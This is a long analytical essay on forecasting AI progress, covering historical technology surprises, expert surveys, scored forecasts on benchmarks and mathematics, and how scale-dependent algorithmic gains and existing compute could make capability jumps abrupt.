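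The quotations behind this argument vary in quality. Wilbur Wright's remark is good evidence that even someone building a technology can badly misjudge when it will arrive, although he made it after a discouraging summer. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. This matches Szilard's account, but Fermi said it before anyone had measured the neutrons released by fission. By 24 February, a news release was quoting him as saying that a chain reaction was certainly possible. Yudkowsky also recalls that Fermi predicted in 1940 that useful nuclear power would take fifty years, but admits that he has no citation.

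A larger problem is that people remember these cases because the doubters were wrong, while correct forecasts that something is fifty years away make dull stories. Yudkowsky accepts that many such forecasts were true, and argues only that experts sound the same whether the technology is near or far. Testing this would require knowing how often experts call a technology distant when it is close, and how often they do so when it is distant. Suppose the figures were 50% and 95%. Hearing experts say "decades away" should then roughly halve the odds that the technology is close. If the first figure were 90%, their opinion would hardly matter. A few famous mistakes are not enough to tell whether the first figure is closer to 50% or 90%.

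Surprise doesn't prove that forecasters did badly, as a reader's comment on the essay shows. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the one comes up. The forecast is correct each time but never gives any warning. The hazard rate is constant, so past failures don't help predict when success will come.

The discovery of fission sharply raised the chance of a nuclear bomb, and specialists in several countries noticed within weeks. For people with the right training, the discovery was close to a fire alarm, and it came more than six years before the bomb. But it didn't produce agreement or fast action. Those who understood the discovery disagreed about whether to keep it secret, and the American government hesitated for three years. The case weakens Yudkowsky's claim that experts cannot recognise a crucial sign,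 but supports his view that such a sign may not get people to act together.

Yudkowsky also cites a conference where prominent AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. Yudkowsky concludes that people who cannot rule out modest feats over two years have no basis for ruling out AGI over ten. This doesn't quite follow, since someone can be unsure about each step of a long project and still be confident that the whole will take a long time. But their hesitation does suggest that the researchers had not worked out a detailed forecast.

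### What usually happens around a major advance

Comparing more technologies also reduces the influence of a few famous stories. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) describes four patterns noticed during AI Impacts' research on jumps. Korzekwa did not test them statistically and sees about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. The examples are also biased towards likely jumps, as that research was.

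First versions of inventions are usually poor, which gives people their best chance of seeing a new method work before it matters much. Inventors concentrate on making something work at all, and neglect most of what would make it useful. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after three weeks. The first equipment for purifying penicillin could not make enough to save the first patient.

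This period of warning can be short, because progress often speeds up after a major advance. Before the laser appeared in 1960, the brightness of the most intense artificial light doubled about every ten years. For more than 15 years afterwards, it doubled about every six months. Doctors performed successful laser eye surgery within 18 months of the laser's invention. Computer hardware is an exception, since it improved smoothly through large changes in the underlying technology.

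Progress also tends to speed up before a major advance. Searchlights and explosive flashes became much brighter in the decades before the laser, and doctors had a powerful new drug against bacterial infections before penicillin. Acceleration might therefore be a weak warning sign. But technological progress in general was speeding up for most of the period these examples come from, so an advance at almost any date would have followed unusually fast progress. Korzekwa thinks this may explain the whole pattern.

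Experts tend to disagree about what will work until someone demonstrates it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some Manhattan Project scientists thought the bomb would fail. Doubts and misunderstandings about penicillin largely caused a ten-year delay in its development. But these experts usually agreed on the outline of the problem and mostly knew which questions remained open, so a list of open questions may give better warning than the date experts predict. In early 1939, for example, the number of neutrons released by each fission was more informative than Fermi's 10% estimate of the chance of a chain reaction.

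Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception to the pattern that first versions work poorly. The Manhattan Project had scarce materials and needed a usable weapon quickly and in secret, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa thinks the same could happen with AI under the right conditions, such as a state project costing billions of dollars. The first system to use an important new method might then be powerful enough to pose a major global risk.

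## Which advances in AI took forecasters by surprise?

AI has a shorter record of surprises than other technologies, but some of the forecasts are precise enough to score. The five main candidates for surprise advances are deep learning in 2012, the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, the transformer in 2017, the gains from model size that GPT-3 showed in 2020, and reasoning models in 2024.

### Deep learning and AlphaGo

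Deep learning was an old idea when it succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had popularised its main training procedure in 1986, and by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read cheques. Most computer vision researchers still preferred to design by hand the features a program should look for. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used two graphics cards built for video games to train AlexNet, which found its own features in 1.2 million labelled photographs. By the measure AI Impacts uses, AlexNet's win in the ImageNet contest was less than ten years ahead of the trend, but it changed researchers' minds about designing features by hand.

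Nobody seems to have published a numerical forecast for that contest. A small group, including Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had long expected neural networks to succeed, and early results suggested they were right. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut errors in transcribing telephone calls by about a third, and a Swiss group trained one that recognised traffic signs more accurately than people did. Within a year of AlexNet's win, most of the leading entries in the contest used deep networks, and Google had bought Hinton's company.

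People did make forecasts for Go, a board game with far too many positions to search. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs, guessed that a machine would need another ten years to beat a top player. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached about the same estimate that year by extending the trend of programs gaining roughly one rank a year. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It used one neural network to select promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it searched only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

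AlphaGo arrived about eight years ahead of the measured trend. Specialists had some warning, because in December 2014 researchers published a network that correctly predicted an expert's next move in 55% of positions. DeepMind also ran AlphaGo on more than a thousand processors, so part of the gap came from spending. The public noticed at once because a champion's defeat is easy to understand.

### The transformer

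The transformer got much less attention when it came out. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and carried forward a summary, which tended to lose the early words. A transformer compares every word with every other word, calculates how much each one matters to the rest, and uses the results to update its representation of each word. It does this for the whole text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

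Eight Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it beat the best earlier English–German system by two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers planned to try it on images, sound and video, so they expected it to be useful beyond translation. But the conference gave their paper only an evening poster session. Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, later recalled seeing within a day that the design removed a serious weakness of earlier networks. OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later. Google followed within months with BERT, which soon became a standard tool in language research.

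Specialists took one to two years to see how useful the transformer was for language, and the public took more than five, until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Surveys suggest that even the specialists revised their forecasts mainly for specific tasks. In 2016 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would write a bestselling novel by 2059. By 2019 that date had moved to 2034, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) suggests that the transformer may be the reason. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the expected date for machines to outperform people at every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. It then came 13 years closer in a single year, after the release of ChatGPT.

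Publishing a breakthrough is not enough to warn people of its effects. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer in 2017, and anyone could read it, but the largest effects appeared only when developers made transformers hundreds of times bigger, which nobody had tried when the paper came out.

### GPT-3 and reasoning models

GPT-3 required almost no new ideas. OpenAI trained a transformer about 800 times the size of Google's largest translation model of 2017. The resulting model could attempt a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Forecasters could not have used the scaling laws that OpenAI researchers had published a few months earlier to predict which abilities would come with a lower error.

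Many people had assumed that a machine would need explicit knowledge of language. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), the writer Robert Wright recalls thinking in 1983 that people would have to build the connection between words and meanings into the machine. Hinton and the computer scientist Richard Sutton were in the minority. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that systems work much better when nobody gives them linguistic knowledge, and Sutton argued in 2019 that methods that exploit more compute win in the long run. In *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, Smith (2026) reports that a panel of experts credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021 and says that few people predicted where AI would be today.

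Reasoning models, by contrast, surprised people because OpenAI kept its results private. Parts of the idea of rewarding reasoning that led to a correct answer were already public. In 2022, for example, researchers at Stanford and Google had trained a model on its own successful reasoning. But outsiders did not know how well the method worked at scale. OpenAI previewed its o1 model in September 2024, more than a year after its first convincing results. The method's importance was obvious by the time DeepSeek released a cheaper rival four months later, about a year and a half after those first results.

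AI's progress on FrontierMath caught outsiders unprepared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, released this set of extremely hard mathematics problems in November 2024, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would be unable to solve the hardest of them for several years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the record score rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, that December. The jump may have been smaller than it looked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI later measured the released model at about 10%, although both the model and the set of problems had changed by then.

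### What the expert surveys recorded

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately when they will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reach a 50% chance for each milestone.

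| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the last from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. The two columns are more than fifty years apart in every survey, though they should nearly match because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They also found that answers depended on the question's wording. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put the even-odds date for every task 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

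The dates are therefore weak evidence. Changes between surveys that ask the same questions are stronger evidence, but they are also hard to interpret. In 2023 the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers seem to have changed their general impression of AI far more than their view of what it would soon do. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample, so the survey may miss the best-informed people.

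An older poll gave an earlier date than any of these surveys did before 2023. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report that experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050. They polled different groups and defined the goal differently, so the earlier date does not necessarily mean their experts were better informed.

### Forecasts about mathematics

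Mathematics is the clearest test because answers are right or wrong. According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, OpenAI researchers were elated about five years ago when a model scored 55% on a set of school problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same problems.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of 12,500 hard problems from school competitions. The best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, but Google's Minerva reached 50.3% in June 2022. Google trained a very large model further on mathematical text, prompted it to work step by step, and used its most common answer from many attempts. Step-by-step prompting became widely known only in January 2022, so the forecasters underestimated progress partly because of a new idea and partly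 because of more compute and data.

Forecasters also underestimated how soon AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest maths contest for school pupils. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other subjects, gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold by 2025, and experts on the subject gave it 8.6%. Early in 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, put it at 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Reasoning training, which hardly anyone had seen working in 2022, was central to both systems.

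The largest error concerned famous unsolved problems. In September 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that carry a million-dollar reward. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents had expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of that kind. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the December 2024 survey gave a date of about 2054. That date does not fit well with the same survey's forecast that AI would be able to do every task by 2042, which should include the work of mathematicians.

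Another group of experts was less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of these experts put the chance of a solution at 30% and another quarter put it at 81%.

### New ideas or visible trends?

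Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, later scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

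Todd gives two reasons for such misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and his forecasts were often halfway between the new pace and the old one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% may represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly without progress speeding up.

One way to allow for this is to use odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. FrontierMath scores went from 2% before o3 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another year at that rate would give 96%. From o3's 24%, the odds only doubled in 2025, and another year at that rate would give 60%. Todd didn't have the year-end score in August, but even the slower projection is almost twice his forecast. The gap between 60% and 96% also shows that a visible trend can be hard to extrapolate, especially just after a jump.

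The table lists eight forecasts that predicted slower progress than occurred, with the most likely main cause of each error. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The task-length forecast is about software tasks that AI can finish 80% of the time.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | New idea and trend |
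| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% likely | Achieved | New idea |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Underrated trend |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Growth sped up |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 | Underrated trend |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Underrated trend |
| Task length, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April | Underrated trend |
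| Famous unsolved maths problem | About 2054 | September 2026 | Unclear |

Four of the eight come mainly from underrating a visible trend, and only one mainly from an unforeseen idea. The Cybench and revenue forecasts come from a survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed. Some explained their low Cybench forecasts by the test's difficulty and did not extend the trend in past scores. Many did extend the revenue trend, assuming two- to threefold growth a year, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The last row is unclear because many people, including Todd, suspected that solving hard problems with known answers might not lead to original work.

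The count probably understates the role of new ideas. Few people write down a forecast that depends on a method they have not thought of, and all four underrated trends were already under way when reasoning models appeared or soon afterwards. The faster pace that Todd underrated began in the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so a new idea may have started the trend that forecasters then expected to fade. The four misses are also not independent evidence, because faster general progress raises scores on every test at once.

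Still, once people knew about reasoning models, progress became easier to predict. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, some of whom had seen o3's results, expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it scored 40.7%. On a set of machine learning research problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts, they expected 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

Even people who follow these trends closely have had to revise their forecasts, as in two 2026 updates that did not depend on a new paradigm. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster than expected. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the amount by which AI was speeding up its own development "very unexpected".

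Forecasting itself is another example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) recounts that the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had caught up, and in September an AI won a leading forecasting tournament for the first time.

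### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known forecasts instead expected progress too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct, that AI would win an olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is a poor guide to the accuracy of forecasters in general. Todd estimates that advances company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

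Others predicted the technology fairly well but misjudged its effects. In 2016 Hinton said that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his later explanation that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, and that he had based his view of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. Regulators have since approved many AI systems to read scans, but the number of radiologists is projected to grow by roughly 26% over the coming decades.

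Speech recognition arrived later than researchers predicted because they had counted on steady improvement in methods that were not good enough, and progress required a new idea. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues thought natural conversation with machines was a few years away, and that they kept saying so for decades. Bill Gates predicted at various times that speech recognition would be mainstream by 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. Meeting the original expectations took nearly thirty more years and, in Pieraccini's words, "a completely different technology".

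## How does one new idea turn into a jump in capability?

A new idea in AI produces a jump in capability only after it beats the existing method with the same amount of compute and someone then applies it on a large scale. It must also improve a skill whose weakness was holding back real work.

### Why a better method can gain more at large scale

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats this gain as a function of compute, *f*(*C*), whereas forecasters often treat it as a fixed number. If the old method uses compute *C*, the new one matches its performance with *C*/*f*(*C*).

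The gain can vary because of the shape of scaling laws. A language model's error in predicting text falls as compute rises, but never below a certain floor, because text is partly unpredictable. The error above the floor roughly follows a power law:

error above the floor = *A* ÷ *C*^*a*

Some improvements lower only the constant *A* and save the same fraction of compute at every model size. An improvement that raises the exponent *a* makes the error fall faster as compute grows, so its advantage keeps increasing.

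Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well with one unit of compute, but the old one has a scaling exponent of 0.06 and the new one 0.08. To match the old method's performance at *C* units of compute, the new method needs *C* to the power 0.06/0.08, or 0.75, so it reduces the compute needed by a factor of *C* to the power 0.25.

| Compute used by the old method | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
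|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1,000 |

A researcher who compared the two methods at one unit would see no gain at all.

### What the transformer was worth

Gundlach and colleagues studied which innovations account for past gains in language models. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped in older or rival components, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

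| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Formula for how each unit responds to its input | 1.17 |
| Method of marking the order of words | 1.44 |
| Rescaling signals before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Procedure for adjusting the weights | 1.67 |
| Schedule for the size of those adjustments | under 1.05 |

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate results for four of the changes made since 2017 gives an expected combined gain of 3.55, but the researchers measured only 1.33. They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

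The second set of experiments compared the transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one word at a time. The researchers trained both designs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights. The exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's gain was about 8 at the smaller of two scales they compared and 29 at the larger, where by their fitted curve it used about 27 times as much compute. Undoing the changes made to transformers since 2017 barely altered the exponent.

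They then extended the curves to the much larger models that developers built. The extrapolated gain is about 77 at the compute typical of 2017. By 2023 it is 352, even for an early style of transformer.

A second shift also mattered more at large scale. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this rebalancing gives only about a 1.2-fold gain for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations, but a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale they use for 2023. The formula assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice exactly, which many may not have done.

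The full reconstruction gives a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Because separate gains multiply, the researchers calculate each one's share on a logarithmic scale. The move to transformers accounts for 72% and the rebalancing for 16%, so two ideas account for 88% of the total. Everything else they included combines to a gain of about 2.6-fold.

On this account, much of the apparently steady invention comes from two old ideas that yield larger gains as developers buy more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works through an earlier version of the results, which ran to 2025 and gave a 21,400-fold total gain in efficiency. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

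### How firm are these numbers?

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. The largest transformer in the experiments was about 6,000 times smaller than GPT-3, and the curves for LSTMs extend to more than 100,000 times the compute the researchers tested. Over that distance, a small error in an exponent causes a large error in the total. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point the researchers measured.

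They also used only one baseline, a one-layer LSTM. They found that a second layer made it worse, but few people have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better tuning could narrow the gap. Even the 2023 figure is for a typical notable model rather than the largest. GPT-3 had already used over 20 times that much compute in 2020.

The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. For example, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each word, grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain over them. A forecaster who uses an old method as the baseline can therefore measure rapid progress even when current methods aren't improving.

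In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) instead fitted a scaling law to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with efficiency improving steadily with the date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Gundlach and colleagues convert this to a 22,000-fold gain, 6.5 times their own total. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents differ or change over time, and some fitted the data almost as well, so we can't tell from historical results alone which account is right.

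The historical method has another weakness. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If developers with better methods use more data, the analysis attributes some of the gains from methods to data. If they use less data because they need less, the analysis overstates progress in methods. In controlled experiments, error falls much faster with more data than Ho and colleagues estimate, which suggests Ho and colleagues overstate the rate of progress about ninefold.

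Whitfill presents this correction as a first pass. Dividing the growth rate by nine also divides the logarithm of the total gain by nine, so the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from an LSTM to a modern transformer alone, even in tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large. The weakness it exposes is still real. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the eight-month estimate, calls the criticism potentially devastating.

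Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Foom & Doom 1*, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, beyond the transformer itself, amount to less than a tenfold gain. He checks this against nanochat, a small program that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could explain a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5, and code that makes fuller use of the chips 2.5. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible and did not measure them. He also takes most of his other figures from Gundlach and colleagues, so his agreement with them adds little evidence.

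Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who sees results that outsiders don't, has described faster progress. He says leading companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x, for a combined gain of perhaps 4x a year. Byrnes suspects this estimate counts some progress twice, for example when engineers restore efficiency that was lost by moving to a larger cluster of chips. But he admits he has never trained a language model.

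Better data may explain much of the disagreement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using public methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text gave a 12-fold gain and the newer methods a 3.7-fold gain. As in the ablations, the gains overlapped. Patel and Han's yearly figure for the two together implies a combined gain of about 15-fold, rather than the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two would give. They warn that choosing text carefully may help small models more than large ones. They also think better methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

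Estimates for recent years are higher and even less certain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how much less compute later models need to match an earlier level of ability, and finds a 16- to 60-fold gain per year for 2023 to 2025, including post-training. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is tenfold per year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a four- to fivefold gain per year using data from Meta's Llama models, but had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale.

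None of these estimates describes a typical single idea. The ablations suggest that most new components give less than a twofold gain, and a gain of hundreds of times required a change in the basic design.

### Do newer ideas change the exponent?

Researchers long thought that changes to a network's design rarely affect the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found a way to change it within the transformer. They add layers partway through training, on the theory that the network learns simple patterns first and needs the depth later. The gain is a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 at twelve times that compute, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵. Their largest run used eight times as much compute as any run included in the fit, and its error was close to the prediction. But this advantage grows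 by only about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM more than doubled.

Mixture of experts may be a larger case. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of sevenfold at 10²² operations and twentyfold at 10²⁰. Both studies find that the advantage grows with compute, but their estimates disagree, so the size of the effect is unclear.

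Changing the procedure that adjusts the weights looks less promising. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 in a simplified mathematical model of learning, but they leave open whether this would happen in a large language model. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports almost identical exponents for several such procedures at large scale.

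### Why existing data centres matter

A better scaling exponent makes a new method's advantage grow with compute, so if compute grows fourfold a year, the advantage grows gradually rather than in a jump. The transformer appeared before anyone had used the very large amounts of compute that suit it best, so its gains came over several years. A new idea can have a much more abrupt effect if the computers needed to exploit it already exist.

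Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and were running the equivalent of perhaps 12 to 16 million. OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million, about 17 times as many as two years earlier. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total.

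An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% of that speed, 300,000 of them would complete 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. The largest training runs are now that size, according to Forethought, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre with roughly 300,000 chips. A developer could therefore take an idea from a test at 10¹⁸ operations to a run 100 million times larger without building anything. If the idea had the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, and the fitted curves held over that range, its gain would grow more than a thousandfold. Nobody has tested the curves that far, but even a small part of that growth would be a large jump.

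Delaying a discovery can therefore make it more abrupt. Forethought gives the example of an idea that would bring a threefold gain today but a hundredfold gain if found years later, when training runs were much larger. Larger runs also make such ideas easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, and researchers could hardly miss it.

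The same chips can also run the finished model. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that a future kind of AI will need only about one gaming graphics card to train or run at a human level. If so, existing chips could run many millions of copies as soon as the first was ready. The prediction is a guess based on how the brain might compute, and today's leading models need far more hardware.

But most existing chips are already in use, and strong demand raised the price of renting them by about 30% in early 2026. A developer with a promising method would have to take chips away from customers or other research, or outbid someone else for them. A company could do this in weeks if its managers were convinced of the method's value, but they would first need evidence from smaller runs.

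### When a small improvement crosses a threshold

Lower error in predicting text is useful only if it lets the model do something new. Many tasks fail if any one step fails, so steady progress on each step can suddenly make the whole task possible. Suppose a task has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task about 12% of the time. If a new method raises that rate to 99% per step, the model completes the task about 82% of the time.

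A missing skill has a similar effect. A model may know enough chemistry and write good enough code to run a long analysis, but fail because it doesn't notice its own mistakes. More knowledge of chemistry won't help much until someone fixes this. A method that teaches the model to check its work could improve its results in many fields at once, because the model already has the other skills it needs.

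In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described dozens of "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On a broad test of academic subjects, for example, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 30 to 50 times as many scored much higher. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted these abilities.

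Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in capability come from how researchers score the answers. As a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right gradually rises, its chance of getting the whole answer right stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When the team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic scores improved smoothly with model size. More than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, which give little or no credit for a near miss.

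This makes the jumps easier to predict, but they still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, and then the correct lines are of no use to its user. A researcher with the right measure can see the ability coming, but other people notice it only when the tool suddenly starts working.

Average performance over many tasks improves more smoothly than performance on a single task. In 2024 David Owen of Epoch AI used models' scores on a set of hard tests to predict the scores of models trained with about ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average score and 18 for individual tasks. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year from about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying measures of general ability explained most of the differences between models, and that several supposedly emergent abilities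 followed a smooth S-shaped curve they could predict from weaker models.

These studies mostly covered models built in the same basic way, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models at about tenfold on tests of science and mathematics. In late 2025 it also found that the best models' score on an index combining dozens of tests had risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. Reasoning training is a natural explanation, but other improvements probably contributed, because the acceleration began about five months before OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. Progress on the index sped up but did not jump, although some mathematics scores rose abruptly.

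Reasoning training also has a threshold. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes finds one. In 100 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has less than a 10% chance of finding a solution, so it usually has nothing to learn from, while a model that succeeds once in 20 tries will almost certainly find one. A training method may therefore seem useless for years and start working once the underlying model is good enough. Forethought thinks this threshold is one reason reinforcement learning works badly in small models, but nobody has measured how the method's gain changes with scale as cleanly as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer.

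### Improving models that already exist

Some techniques don't require a new model. Step-by-step prompting only changes the instructions. Another technique is to sample many answers and take the most common one, as Google did with Minerva. This works because correct attempts reach the same answer, while mistakes tend to differ. If a model is right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts, the most common answer in a large enough sample will almost always be the right one.

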